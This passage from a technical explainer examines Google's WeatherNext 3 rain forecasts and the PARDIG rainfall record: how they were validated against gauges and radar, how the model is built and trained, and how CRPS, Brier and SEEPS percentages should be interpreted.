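Ground radar infers rain from echoes too, so the researchers also used hourly readings from 36,678 gauges, taken from 2018 to 2023. The gauges belong to national weather services and citizen networks, among others. The researchers started with 46,298 stations and removed those with short records, duplicate feeds, wrong coordinates or implausibly frequent rain. In another version of the paper's abstract, on Google DeepMind's website, Shalev and colleagues mention about 28,000 stations and leave out MSWEP.

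At 1 mm per hour, PARDIG had a higher CSI than IMERG Final at 89.9% of the gauges. IMERG scored higher at 4.6%, and at the remaining 5.5% their scores were within 0.01 of each other. The average CSI was 0.36 for PARDIG and 0.28 for IMERG. These scores are lower than in the comparisons with US and Japanese radar, partly because a gauge samples only one point.

In the tropics and subtropics, between 30° south and 30° north, PARDIG did better than IMERG at 96.8% of the gauges, with an average CSI of 0.36 against 0.24. This is encouraging for the regions where Google says forecasts should improve most. But that belt covers half of the Earth's surface and had only 2,841 of the gauges, fewer than 8%, so large parts of it remain untested.

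PARDIG also did better than MSWEP at 65.4% of all gauges and worse at 19.9%. MSWEP had an advantage here because it uses data from many of the same gauges, while PARDIG uses none.

### The overlap between training and test years

The main tests cover years that the researchers also used for training. This would be a serious flaw in most machine-learning work, because a network can memorise its training data and then score better on it than on new data.

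Shalev and colleagues reply that they trained PARDIG only on satellite measurements, never on ground radar or gauges. The GPM swath also covered only a few percent of the places and hours in the ground-based tests, so PARDIG could not have memorised the correct answers for the rest. PARDIG did just as well in 2024 and 2025, after its training data ended. At 1 mm per hour, its CSI in those two years was 0.49 and 0.48 over the United States, and 0.51 and 0.49 over Japan.

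The network had memorised some of its training data, though. Against the GPM radar, its CSI at 1 mm per hour fell from about 0.51 in the training years to 0.47 in the two later ones. Its scores against ground radar showed no such fall, which is good evidence that memorisation did not inflate them. The European and gauge scores cannot be checked in the same way, because EURADCLIM's data and the gauge test both ended in 2023.

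### Where the record is weak

IMERG did better at only a few gauges, mostly in high mountains outside the tropics, such as parts of the Rockies and the Alps. Over the Alps, PARDIG has too little precipitation in winter relative to summer, whereas IMERG, MSWEP and even ERA5 closely follow the seasonal pattern in the European radar record.

The researchers aren't sure why, but they suspect the GPM radar, which has trouble detecting light snow and drizzle. A network trained on the radar's measurements will learn to miss light precipitation too. In an average hour, PARDIG has at least 0.1 mm of precipitation over 7.4% of the globe, compared with 10.2% for IMERG Final and 18.2% for ERA5. ERA5 is known to have too much light rain, but PARDIG may well have too little.

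Beyond about 50° north and south, PARDIG has less precipitation on average than any other record in the comparison. Geostationary satellites see these regions at a steep slant, so their images contain less information. Beyond 67° there are no radar measurements to learn from, and the researchers advise caution with the estimates there.

The time of day when rain peaks is uncertain in some tropical regions. In South America's monsoon region, central Africa and South Asia, PARDIG's rain peaks about an hour later than ERA5's and one to two hours earlier than IMERG's. ERA5's rain is known to peak too early, but these regions lack dense ground radar, so the researchers can't tell whether PARDIG or IMERG is closer to the truth.

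A long version of PARDIG extends the record back to 1999. SatWeave starts only in 2016, so this version uses older satellite images with three bands instead of 11, microwave readings from other satellites, and ERA5, this time including its computed rain. The long version scores nearly as well as the main one for recent years, but its average rainfall between 60° south and 60° north is 13% lower in 2001–2005 than in 2016–2023. The researchers attribute this mainly to the sparser satellite data of the time. Rasp and colleagues list PARDIG data from 1999 onwards among WeatherNext 3's training data, so the model may have learned from some years in which the record understates rainfall.

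### The public release

When Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026, outsiders had little evidence by which to judge PARDIG. Rasp and colleagues called it "novel" and "experimental" and cited an internal analysis in which it matched radar and gauges more closely than IMERG did. The detailed tests came in November with the PARDIG paper. Google also made the data openly available that month, which Google DeepMind announced on 13 November in *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026).

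Anyone can now download both versions of PARDIG and use them, even commercially, if they credit the source. The long version covers 1999 to 2023. The main version starts in 2016, and Google adds new estimates about two to eight hours after the time they describe. Other researchers can therefore compare PARDIG with gauges and radars that Google didn't use. But they can't examine the exact data behind WeatherNext 3, because Google trained it on a slightly earlier internal version of PARDIG, with a similar network and similar inputs.

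## How WeatherNext 3 produces a rain forecast

WeatherNext 3 starts each forecast without a map of current rain because neither PARDIG nor the final version of IMERG is ready in time. It learned from both records in training, but in daily use it has to infer the current rain from clouds, humidity and wind. For example, the run with a start time of 09:00 Universal Time, which reaches users at about 16:00, has to infer the rain at 09:00.

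### The input data

Google assembles the input for this run at about 15:00. The newest ECMWF analysis available by then describes the atmosphere at 06:00. Rasp and colleagues therefore use the 09:00 state predicted by the HRES forecast that starts from this analysis. They add the state for 03:00 so that the input also contains the recent change in the weather. Each state includes temperature, humidity and wind at 13 levels of the atmosphere on a 0.25° grid. Values near the surface, such as air pressure and cloud cover, are also on a finer 0.1° grid.

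The satellite images come from SatWeave, the 11-band mosaic that is also an input to PARDIG. WeatherNext 3 receives 12 hourly mosaics, in this case from 03:00 to 14:00, so the last one is five hours newer than the 09:00 atmospheric state.

The images mainly show the upper parts of clouds. *Prithvi-Precip* (Pfreundschuh, Kummerow and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another AI rain model, explains that visible and infrared light can't penetrate far into clouds, so such images contain limited information about rain near the ground. Microwave sensors on lower satellites get a more direct signal from rain, but WeatherNext 3 doesn't use their readings directly.

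Rasp and colleagues count lead time from 09:00, but the input includes images of clouds up to 14:00. A rain total for the six hours to 15:00, one of the paper's shortest lead times, is therefore closer to a reconstruction than a forecast, and the period is over before anyone receives it. The researchers note that nobody uses six-hour forecasts in practice.

### From the grid to a mesh and back

The 0.1° grid has about 6.5 million points, too many for a network to compare each one with all the others. WeatherNext 3 therefore transfers the data to a mesh of 40,962 nodes, spaced about 110 km apart. The mesh is made by splitting each triangular face of a 20-sided solid into four smaller triangles, then repeating the split five more times. Each grid point passes information to nearby nodes, and each node stores a summary of its surroundings as 1,024 numbers.

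A transformer with 32 layers then updates the nodes. In each layer, a node combines its own numbers with those of other nodes, using weights that the network calculates from the current weather. In PARDIG's network, which has the same mesh design, a single layer connects nodes up to about 3,500 km apart. Over many layers, conditions anywhere on the globe can influence the forecast for one town.

The mesh nodes are 110 km apart, too far to represent individual showers, so the finer detail bypasses the mesh. The network keeps a processed copy of the data at every grid point, adds the results from the mesh to this copy, and calculates the forecast for each point from the sum.

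One pass through the network covers six hours. In the example, the first pass gives the weather from 10:00 to 15:00 and the second from 16:00 to 21:00, with a separate rain total for each hour. WeatherNext 2 needed a second network to fill in the hours between its six-hour steps. WeatherNext 3 feeds the results of each pass, including predicted satellite images and rain, into the next one. The four long runs a day use 60 passes to forecast 15 days ahead, while the hourly runs in between stop after eight.

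On its first pass, the network has no rain forecast to use as input, but on later passes it can use its own. Rasp and colleagues prepared it for the first pass by hiding the rain inputs 90% of the time during training.

### How the 64 members differ

For each ensemble member and each six-hour step, WeatherNext 3 draws a short list of random numbers and uses it to adjust the values inside the network. Without this randomness, the network would produce the same forecast every time it received the same input. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called a functional generative network, which Google also used for WeatherNext 2.

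The model applies one list of random numbers to the whole globe, so the forecasts for neighbouring places change together. For example, a member may have a storm further east rather than random specks of rain. Alet and colleagues found that the members had realistic spatial patterns even though the training scored each location separately.

The random numbers represent uncertainty about the weather, but the network itself may also be wrong. To allow for this, Google trained two copies of the network from different random starting values and uses both in the ensemble. WeatherNext 2 used four copies. WeatherNext 3 also randomly switches off parts of the network for each ensemble member at each step, a technique called dropout.

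Dropout, which switches off parts of the network, corrects for too little spread in the ensemble. A network learns to base the spread of its forecasts on its errors in training, which are usually smaller than its errors on new weather, so the spread is too small. In training, Rasp and colleagues switch off the same parts for every forecast in a comparison, so that the network doesn't learn to use dropout as a source of spread. When the network is in use, they switch off different parts for each ensemble member, which adds the missing spread.

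A single member's forecast takes about 6.3 minutes on four of Google's AI chips.

### Three rain outputs from one network

WeatherNext 3 has a separate output for each of its three sources of rainfall training data, so a forecast can contain three different amounts of rain for the same place and hour. All three outputs use the same mesh and the same internal description of the weather.

| Output | Training data | Record starts | Totals | Weight in training |
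|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | ERA5 to 2015, HRES from 2016 | 1959 | 1 hour and 6 hours | 0.05 each |
| IMERG | NASA's satellite-based estimate | 2000 | 1 hour | 0.543 |
| PARDIG | Google's AI-made estimate | 1999 | 1 hour | 0.75 |

The weights determine how much an error in each output adds to the total training penalty. An error in PARDIG rain adds 15 times as much as an equally large error in analysis rain, after the researchers put both on a common scale. It also adds more than an error in near-ground temperature, which has a weight of 0.5. Training therefore pushed the network strongly toward better predictions of PARDIG and IMERG, and only weakly toward better analysis rain. Rasp and colleagues list the weights without explaining how they chose them.

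### Training on pairs of forecasts

The training penalty is a version of CRPS that needs only two forecasts at a time. The network makes both from the same input but with different random numbers. If the recorded amount for a place and hour lies between the two forecasts, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty is the difference between the recorded amount and the nearer forecast.

If 10 mm of rain and no rain are equally likely, a network that forecasts each half the time will get both of its forecasts wrong a quarter of the time. It gets a penalty of 10 in those cases and zero otherwise, so its average penalty is 2.5, compared with 5 for a network that always forecasts 5 mm. The network can't make one forecast high and the other low on purpose, because it produces them independently.

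When each place is scored separately, a network can get the right local spread by making some members too wet almost everywhere and others too dry, because rain at any one place is very uncertain. Rasp and colleagues found large biases of this kind in individual members, which would matter to anyone adding up the rain over a large area.

To correct them, the researchers also calculated CRPS for each forecast's global average and added it to the penalty at 0.3 times the weight of the corresponding rain output. Global average rainfall is much more predictable than rain in one place because local errors largely cancel out, so members that are too wet or too dry overall stand out in the average. Rasp and colleagues call the fix simple but effective.

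Most of the training used coarse data. The researchers trained the network for 500,000 rounds on a 1° grid, with cells about 110 km wide at the equator, before moving to 0.25°. They used the 0.1° grid only for the last 18,000 rounds that affected rain. In those final stages, they also trained the network on longer sequences of up to eight passes, or two days.

The tests on 2024 weather used a version trained on data up to the end of 2023. The version that now supplies forecasts was trained on data up to 30 June 2026, and Google cautions in its Earth Engine catalogue that this version's accuracy may differ from the published results.

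### How much the rainfall data explain

The three outputs come from the same network and use the same satellite images, start times and grid, so comparing them tests the effect of the training data. Shalev and colleagues scored them against six-hour totals over the United States from MRMS, the mainly radar-based record. At a lead time of 6 hours, the PARDIG output's CRPS was about 15% lower than the IMERG output's and 30% lower than the analysis output's. This implies that the IMERG output's CRPS was about 18% lower than the analysis output's, so training on either satellite-based record gave better forecasts than training on the analysis.

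The 30% equals the largest reduction in CRPS against MRMS that the WeatherNext 3 paper reports relative to WeatherNext 2 and ENS. If both figures apply to similar lead times, the new model's analysis output was about as accurate as the older forecasts. The larger network, finer grid and satellite images would then have done little by themselves to improve rain forecasts, and much of the early gain over the United States would come from the new training data.

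But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rainfall record. The analysis output had only a fifteenth of the PARDIG output's weight in training, which may explain some of its disadvantage. It also used a hidden description of the weather from a network that had learned from PARDIG and IMERG, which could have made its forecasts better or worse. A fairer test, which Google hasn't published, would train three separate models, each with one rainfall record and the same weight.

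The IMERG output has a lower error than the PARDIG output when the researchers score both against IMERG, as its training would suggest. Against 24-hour totals from rain gauges, the two have similar CRPS. For the chance of exceeding 0.2, 1 or 4 mm in six hours, the PARDIG output did better against both the gauges and MRMS. It is also sharper, although, according to Google's *Benefits and limitations*, its individual members show stronger hexagonal patterns from the mesh.

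Shalev and colleagues give the 15% and 30% figures only for a lead time of 6 hours, so we can infer little from them about forecasts of tomorrow's rain. Other models provide some evidence about longer lead times. Laxmi, which Schmitt and colleagues trained on IMERG, kept a small part of its advantage even ten days ahead, but they also scored it against IMERG.

Pfreundschuh and colleagues avoided that problem. They started from Prithvi-WxC, an AI model trained on NASA's MERRA-2 reanalysis, and trained it further to forecast rain up to 96 hours ahead. They trained one version on MERRA-2's rain data and another on IMERG's, then compared the forecasts with US radar data and measurements from 524 automatic weather stations in Brazil. The IMERG version was more accurate, and the improvement remained substantial over the full 96 hours. The model's grid was about five times as coarse as WeatherNext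 3's, so the gain may be a different size for WeatherNext 3. Still, the result makes it plausible that better rainfall data also improve WeatherNext 3's forecasts a day or more ahead.

### What hourly updates add

Because Google runs WeatherNext 3 every hour, the newest run available at 16:00 is the one from 09:00. If Google ran it only every six hours, the newest would be the one from 06:00. To predict the rain in the hour ending at 18:00, the model therefore has to forecast 9 hours ahead instead of 12.

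The saving varies over the day. It is zero at 13:00, because the 06:00 run is the newest on either schedule. It then grows by an hour each hour and reaches five hours at 18:00, just before the next six-hourly run arrives. The average is about two and a half hours.

These examples use the paper's assumed delay of 7 hours. Google's delivery timetable gives 7 hours 10 minutes for the hourly runs, so a user at exactly 16:00 would still have the 08:00 run. The four long runs take 7 hours 45 minutes, compared with 6 hours 50 minutes for WeatherNext 2. For almost an hour after each WeatherNext 2 delivery, its newest forecast therefore has a later start time than WeatherNext 3's.

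Rasp and colleagues compared hourly and six-hourly updates by running the same model on both schedules and scoring its hourly PARDIG rain against IMERG. Hourly updating gained 2–3 hours of lead time, so a forecast for 10 hours ahead was about as accurate as one for 7 or 8 hours ahead on the six-hourly schedule. The improvement was largest in the first hours.

The 09:00 and 06:00 runs both use ECMWF's 06:00 analysis, so the new information in the 09:00 run comes from three more hours of satellite images. The result is therefore good evidence that the images help with short-range rain forecasts. It may overstate the benefit somewhat, because IMERG also uses infrared images from geostationary satellites.

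Data that are a few hours fresher help much more with forecasting a thunderstorm this afternoon than rain tomorrow. For conditions higher in the atmosphere, Rasp and colleagues equate a 5% lower CRPS with about six hours of extra lead time. At that rate, data 2–3 hours fresher would lower CRPS by about 2%. Rain forecasts may lose accuracy at a different rate, but fresher data are very unlikely to explain much of a 50% gain a day or more ahead.

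Hourly updating also does not improve the paper's main CRPS results for rain, because Rasp and colleagues used only the 00:00 and 12:00 runs and counted lead time from those start times. The satellite images can still improve these results, because each run includes images from up to five hours after its start.

### The changes that remain mixed together

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove one part of a model, retrain it and measure how its performance changes. Google hasn't published a full set of ablations for WeatherNext 3, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the satellite images, the finer grid and the larger network each contributed to the improvement in rain forecasts.

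The best substitute evidence on the satellite images comes from another experiment by Pfreundschuh and colleagues, who added satellite data to their model separately from the change in rainfall data. The benefit was largest at short lead times, especially in the tropics and subtropics, and faded at longer ones. Their model also used microwave readings, so images from geostationary satellites alone might help less.

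The finer grid probably helps too, but by an unknown amount. For near-surface variables, Rasp and colleagues checked how much of the advantage over WeatherNext 2 came from the change from 0.25° to 0.1° by scoring both models only at points that lie on both grids. WeatherNext 3 was still better, but by a smaller margin, so resolution explained part of the gain. They don't describe a similar check for rain forecasts scored against satellites, radar or gauges.

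Schmitt and colleagues compared Laxmi, which has a 0.25° grid, with a 1° model also trained on IMERG. Laxmi was more accurate, and its advantage was largest 5 to 12 days ahead. But its advantage over NeuralGCM, which has an even coarser grid, was largest at the shortest lead times, so they concluded that resolution alone couldn't account for the differences.

The effect of network size is the least certain. WeatherNext 3's transformer has 32 layers, up from 24 in WeatherNext 2, and stores 1,024 numbers per node instead of 768. If the layers have the same proportions, the new transformer is about 2.4 times as large. A larger network can learn more complicated relationships between clouds, air and rain, but Google changed the network's size, training data and inputs together.

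## How the accuracy of a rain forecast is scored

Google's detailed percentages for rain compare CRPS values and, on its developer site, Brier scores. Both scores measure errors in forecast probabilities, not the share of forecasts that were correct.

### CRPS

For an ensemble of M members, where each x is one member's rain amount and y is the amount in the reference data, the formula is

CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

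The first term is the members' average distance from the recorded amount. The second is half their average distance from one another, taken over all M² pairs, including each member paired with itself. The score is in millimetres, and a perfect forecast scores zero.

Suppose that 2 mm of rain fell and that the four members of ensemble A forecast 0, 1, 3 and 8 mm. On average they are 2.5 mm from the recorded amount and 3.25 mm from one another, counting each member's zero distance from itself. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, so it is 2.5 − 1.625 = 0.875 mm. Ensemble B forecasts 0, 1, 2 and 4 mm. Its averages are 1.25 and 1.625 mm, so its CRPS is 1.25 − 0.8125 = 0.4375 mm, which is 50% lower.

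A single forecast has no other members to differ from, so its CRPS is the size of its error, as Rasp and colleagues note in the WeatherBench 2 paper. Ensemble A therefore scores the same as a single forecast that is wrong by 0.875 mm.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast with a 40% chance of rain scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the day stays dry and 0.6² = 0.36 if it rains. A forecast with a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it stays dry and 0.64 if it rains. The published score is the average over many places and times.

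Because of the squaring, a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability. Over many days when rain is 20% likely, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average, while forecasts of 0% and 40% both score a worse 0.20. Statisticians call such a score "proper", and CRPS is also proper.

Loveday and Hertneky explain that CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. The table shows this sum for ensembles A and B. Each contribution is the Brier score for a range of thresholds multiplied by the width of that range.

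| Threshold | A: chance of more rain | A: contribution | B: chance of more rain | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 mm | 75% | 0.0625 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| 1–2 mm | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2–3 mm | 50% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 3–4 mm | 25% | 0.0625 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 4–8 mm | 25% | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Total (CRPS) | | 0.875 | | 0.4375 |

### What a 50% reduction means

Although B's error is half of A's, both ensembles give a 75% chance of more than 0.5 mm, so they are equally useful for deciding whether to take an umbrella. B is better only for thresholds above the 2 mm that fell, mainly because none of its members forecasts 8 mm. That could matter to a builder who can work through light rain but not through 5 mm.

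CRPS doesn't count hits and misses, and a forecast of a 30% chance of rain isn't simply right or wrong on any one day. A 50% lower CRPS therefore doesn't mean that half as many forecasts are wrong, or that forecasts that used to be right 50% of the time are now right 100% of the time.

Percentage changes in the Brier score need careful reading because the score squares the error. On the dry day in the earlier example, lowering the forecast chance of rain from 40% to 20% halves the error but reduces the score by 75%. A 50% reduction in the score only requires lowering the forecast from 40% to about 28%, and few people would change their plans over that difference.

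The lowest possible average score also depends on the weather. When rain is 20% likely given everything a forecaster could know, even the ideal forecast scores 0.16 on average, so a rival forecast that scores 0.20 can be improved by at most 20%. Where dry weather is almost certain, the ideal score is close to zero, so a new model can remove nearly all of a rival forecast's error. A 50% reduction therefore means that at least half of the rival forecast's error was avoidable. False drizzle on dry days is one of the easiest errors to avoid.

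### How dry places can lower the average

Dry places strongly influence an average score because there are so many of them. In an invented example, 90 of 100 places are dry and 10 are wet.

| | CRPS at the 90 dry places | CRPS at the 10 wet places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.10 mm | 1.0 mm | 0.19 mm |
| New model | 0.01 mm | 1.0 mm | 0.109 mm |

The average error falls by 43%, but the forecasts are no better where it rains. To get the same average by improving only the forecasts for wet places, the new model would have to cut the error there from 1.0 to 0.19 mm, or by 81%.

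The change at the dry places is smaller than it looks. If half of the old model's members forecast 0.4 mm of drizzle at a dry place and the rest forecast none, its CRPS there is 0.10 mm. If only 16% of the new model's members forecast that drizzle, its CRPS is about 0.01 mm. The new forecast is better, and people in those places will see fewer false warnings of light rain, but that is not what most people would expect from a large improvement in rain forecasts.

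Real models can improve in wet and dry places at once, so the toy case doesn't show that WeatherNext 3's gain came from dry places. That possibility is still worth checking, because models trained on ERA5 learn its excess of light rain, and Rasp and colleagues found the largest gains in the Brier score near the threshold between rain and no rain.

This kind of gain could last well beyond the first day. *Developments in precipitation verification* (Rodwell, 2011) breaks down the errors in ECMWF's forecasts for Europe in the winter of 2009/10. The error from forecasting light rain on days that stayed dry was nearly the same at every lead time from 1 to 10 days. ECMWF has changed its model many times since then, but a competing model with this fault would be relatively easy to beat a day or more ahead.

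Scoring only the places where it rained would reward a model that forecasts rain everywhere, because the score would leave out its false alarms. Loveday and Hertneky call a related problem the forecaster's dilemma. Forecasters judged only on extreme events have to choose between their honest forecast and an exaggerated one that will score better. To avoid this, Loveday and Hertneky scored every case but counted only the thresholds that matter for heavy rain, a method called threshold-weighted CRPS.

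### Fair and ordinary CRPS

The formula above, the ordinary version of CRPS, slightly penalises small ensembles because a few members can't represent the full range of possible outcomes. The fair version corrects for this by estimating the score the same system would get with an unlimited number of members. It leaves out the pairs of each member with itself, so 2M² becomes 2M(M − 1).

With four members, the correction is large. It lowers Ensemble A's score from 0.875 to 0.333 mm and B's from 0.4375 to 0.167 mm, but B's score is still 50% lower than A's. The correction shrinks as the ensemble grows. For a well-calibrated ensemble of M members, the ordinary score is higher than the fair one by a fraction 1/M on average, which is 25% for 4 members and 2% for 50.

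The choice between the fair and ordinary versions matters most in training, where WeatherNext 3 makes only two forecasts at a time. The fair version subtracts half the distance between them, while the ordinary version subtracts only a quarter. The ordinary version would reward the network too little for spread, so Rasp and colleagues trained the model with the fair one.

The published results use the ordinary version for WeatherNext 3, partly because it reflects the forecasts that users receive. The fair version also assumes that all members come from the same system, whereas WeatherNext 3's come from two separately trained networks. The results use the fair version only for ENS, because the researchers had downloaded just 48 of its members.

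This mismatch slightly favours ENS, so it can't have inflated Google's percentages. If ENS were well calibrated, using the ordinary version for its full ensemble would raise a 50% reduction to about 51% and a 10% reduction to about 12%. The real effect is probably smaller, because ENS's members tend to be too similar to one another.

### What "up to" covers

"Up to 50%" means only that the largest improvement in a set of comparisons reached 50%. The set can be large. A 15-day forecast contains 60 six-hour rain totals, and scoring each one at three rainfall thresholds, against one rival forecast and one rainfall record, produces 180 percentages. Adding rivals, records or regions produces more.

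Even for one place and time, the measured improvement can vary widely with the rainfall thresholds scored. Ensemble B's error is no lower than ensemble A's for thresholds below 2 mm, but it is 50% lower over all thresholds and 80% lower for thresholds above 3 mm. A developer could accurately describe B as "up to 80%" better, although many users would notice no difference.

In its paper, Google varied the lead time, threshold, rival and rainfall record. Its reductions of 60%, 30% and 10% are each a best result, so their average would not be a typical gain. Google also gives no average alongside the 50% in its launch post. The claim there is for forecasts "a day or more ahead", so it would hold if the gain were 50% at 24 hours and much smaller on every later day.

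### How ECMWF scores rain

ECMWF tracks its progress with a few headline scores. The two primary scores measure the accuracy of forecasts of air pressure patterns and temperature higher in the atmosphere, while the rain scores are supplementary. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports three scores for rain, all based on 24-hour totals from weather stations outside the tropics.

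| Score | Type of forecast | ECMWF reports the lead time at which skill falls below | Typical lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEPS | Single forecast | 45% | 3–4 days |
| CRPS skill score | Ensemble | 10% | About 7 days |
| Diagonal skill score | Ensemble | 20% | About 7 days |

The CRPS skill score is 1 − (CRPS of the forecast ÷ CRPS of climatology). Climatology here is a forecast based only on how often each amount of rain has fallen at that place in the past. A score of 10% means that the ensemble's error is 10% lower than that of a forecast that ignores the current weather. ECMWF's ensemble, one of the best in the world, falls to that level after about a week.

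Google's percentages use the same formula, with a rival forecast in place of climatology. They measure only the improvement over that rival, so a user can't tell from them how good either forecast is. A 50% reduction in error could turn a poor forecast into a mediocre one or a good forecast into an excellent one.

ECMWF expresses these scores as lead times, which makes progress easier to understand. Rodwell found that ECMWF's rain forecasts gained about two days from 1993 to 2011, meaning that a six-day forecast had become about as good as a four-day forecast used to be. Forecasts for the tropics were still about four days behind those for the rest of the world. ECMWF reports in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* that its AI model gains up to one day for rain. Rasp and colleagues don't convert their main CRPS reductions for rain into days or hours.

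ECMWF also reports that in 2025 its physics-based forecasts had their largest overall improvement in more than a decade, yet their skill for rain rose by only 0.5–1%. That figure comes from a different comparison, so it can't be compared directly with Google's 50%. But it suggests that a gain that large involves something other than the usual yearly progress in forecasting, such as a change in the rainfall data used for training.

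### SEEPS and the reward for forecasting dry weather

ECMWF's researchers designed SEEPS partly to deal with the many dry days in rainfall records. It sorts days into dry, light rain and heavy rain. The researchers set the line between light and heavy rain for each place and month so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. In Europe, that line is usually between 3 and 15 mm.

The penalty for a wrong category depends on how common each category is. The table gives the penalties for a place where half of all days are dry, calculated with the formula in the WeatherBench 2 paper.

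| | Dry day | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Forecast: light rain | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Forecast: heavy rain | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

At this place, one day in three has light rain and one in six has heavy rain. A model that always forecasts dry weather gets an average penalty of 1 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/6 = 1. Always forecasting light rain, or always heavy rain, also gives 1. A model can therefore get a better score only by distinguishing wetter days from drier ones. In a drier place, where 80% of days are dry, the penalty is 10 for forecasting dry weather on a day with heavy rain and about 0.6 for forecasting light rain on a dry day.

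SEEPS does not distinguish between amounts of heavy rain. If the threshold for heavy rain is 10 mm, a forecast of 12 mm gets a perfect score on a day with 100 mm. SEEPS also scores only single forecasts. For ensembles, ECMWF uses the diagonal score, which *SEEPS4ALL* (Ben-Bouallègue, Prieto-Nemesio and colleagues, 2026) describes as the equivalent of SEEPS for probabilities. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) describes the diagonal score as a weighted version of CRPS.

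### Why specialists use several scores

Different scores can lead to different conclusions about the same forecasts, as squared error and SEEPS did for HRES and GraphCast. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in November 2024, Haiden and colleagues found that its rain forecasts improved on SEEPS and the diagonal score but not on the CRPS skill score.

The diagonal score gives more weight to discrimination, while the CRPS skill score is more sensitive to calibration. A forecast discriminates well if it gives higher chances of rain before wet days than before dry ones. It is well calibrated if, for example, it rains about 30% of the time when the forecast chance is 30%. A forecast can have one quality without the other. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a dry day.

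Rasp and colleagues acknowledge in the WeatherNext 3 paper that specialists have not agreed on the best score for rain forecasts. They use CRPS as their main score and add Brier scores for several thresholds, a calibration check, and a version of CRPS for the average or highest rainfall in a larger area. They don't report SEEPS or the diagonal score.

Rasp and colleagues checked the calibration of forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in six hours against IMERG data. WeatherNext 3's probabilities matched the actual frequency of rain better than those of WeatherNext 2 and ENS, which were overconfident, and they remained well calibrated over the full 15 days. Better calibration therefore probably explains some of the reduction in CRPS against IMERG. The researchers don't report how much comes from calibration and how much from better distinguishing wet periods from dry ones.

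## Three records of the rain that fell, and three different gains

WeatherNext 3 reduced CRPS by up to 60% measured against IMERG, up to 30% against MRMS and up to 10% against rain gauges. All three figures are for 2024 forecasts and compare WeatherNext 3 with WeatherNext 2 and ENS. Rasp and colleagues used three rainfall records because none is perfect and the records often differ.

The gap between 60% and 10% arises because WeatherNext 3 was trained on one of the three records, gauges measure rain at a single point, and the tests cover different places and periods.

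### IMERG

Most of IMERG's data comes from microwave sensors on low-orbit satellites. Raindrops and ice in clouds change the microwaves that reach a sensor from below, and an algorithm converts the readings into rain rates. According to NASA's catalogue entry for IMERG, *GPM IMERG Final Precipitation L3 1 month 0.1 degree x 0.1 degree*, the agency calibrates these rates to data from the GPM Core Observatory, the satellite whose radar data trained PARDIG's network. It then puts them on a grid of about 10 km, with one value per cell for every half hour.

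In most half hours, no microwave sensor passes over a given place. NASA fills the gaps with a technique called morphing, which moves the observed rain patterns along using the speed and direction of rain and moisture in a reanalysis. If one satellite detects a band of rain at noon and another detects it 80 km further east at 14:00, IMERG will show the band about halfway between the two places at 13:00. A shower that forms at 12:15 and dies out by 13:45 may not appear in the microwave data. When the nearest overpass is more than about 90 minutes away, infrared images from geostationary satellites become important too, but these mainly show cloud tops.

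Google used the final version of IMERG, in which NASA adjusts the half-hourly values so that they add up to a monthly total based on both satellites and rain gauges. If that total is 20% higher than the satellite-only total, the recorded rain rises by about 20%, but the adjustment doesn't add storms that the satellites missed.

Morphing makes IMERG smoother than real rain. Shalev and colleagues compared maps of rain over the United States one hour apart and found a correlation of 0.51 in IMERG but 0.33 in MRMS, so IMERG's rain patterns change too slowly. Part of the difference arises because IMERG gives half-hour averages, while the MRMS maps were snapshots. IMERG's areas of rain are also too broad. In IMERG, the amounts at two places became nearly unrelated when the places were 290–300 km apart, compared with 150–170 km in MRMS.

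Xiong, Tang and Yang (2025), in *Continental evaluation of GPM IMERG V07B precipitation on a sub-daily scale*, compared version 7 of IMERG, which Google used, with hourly ground measurements in the United States, western Europe and East Asia. The median bias in rainfall amount was only 7%, but IMERG showed rain too often and too lightly. It was poor at detecting both drizzle and rain heavier than 5 mm per hour, and it was least accurate in the afternoon.

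The median Kling–Gupta efficiency was 0.31. This score combines errors in the average, the variability and the correlation with the measurements. A perfect record scores 1, and a record with the right average but no variation scores −0.41. Since IMERG's average was nearly right, most of the shortfall must come from recording rain in the wrong hours or the wrong amounts.

Snow, mountains and coasts are especially difficult. *IMERG V07 Release Notes* (Huffman, Bolvin and colleagues, 2024) advises users to examine IMERG's snowfall estimates critically, because the Core Observatory's rates for snow over land are too low and IMERG inherits this error. IMERG can also greatly overestimate precipitation in isolated spots at high latitudes. In part of eastern Siberia, its estimates averaged more than 1 mm per hour throughout December 2023, or more than 740 mm that month.

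### MRMS

MRMS combines data from about 180 ground radars and adjusts the result using rain gauge measurements. The radars scan continuously, so MRMS doesn't need morphing to fill gaps between satellite passes. Its original grid has pixels about 1 km wide, much finer than IMERG's.

A radar still measures rain indirectly, from the strength of the echo. A raindrop twice as wide returns about 64 times the echo but holds only 8 times the water, so a few large drops can look like a downpour. The gauge adjustment corrects some of these errors. Mountains also block radar beams, and a beam rises as it travels, so it can miss what happens below it.

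Rasp and colleagues left out areas with poor radar quality. The 30% gain therefore applies to the well-observed parts of the contiguous United States, which covers less than 2% of the Earth's surface.

They consider MRMS more accurate than IMERG. The two records often disagree even on whether it rained, and when they do, no forecast can match both. In the hourly comparison by Shalev and colleagues, only 54% of the cases with at least 0.2 mm in IMERG also had that much in MRMS, and 58% of the cases with that much in MRMS also had it in IMERG. For at least 15 mm in an hour, the figures were 19% and 7%, respectively.

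### Rain gauges

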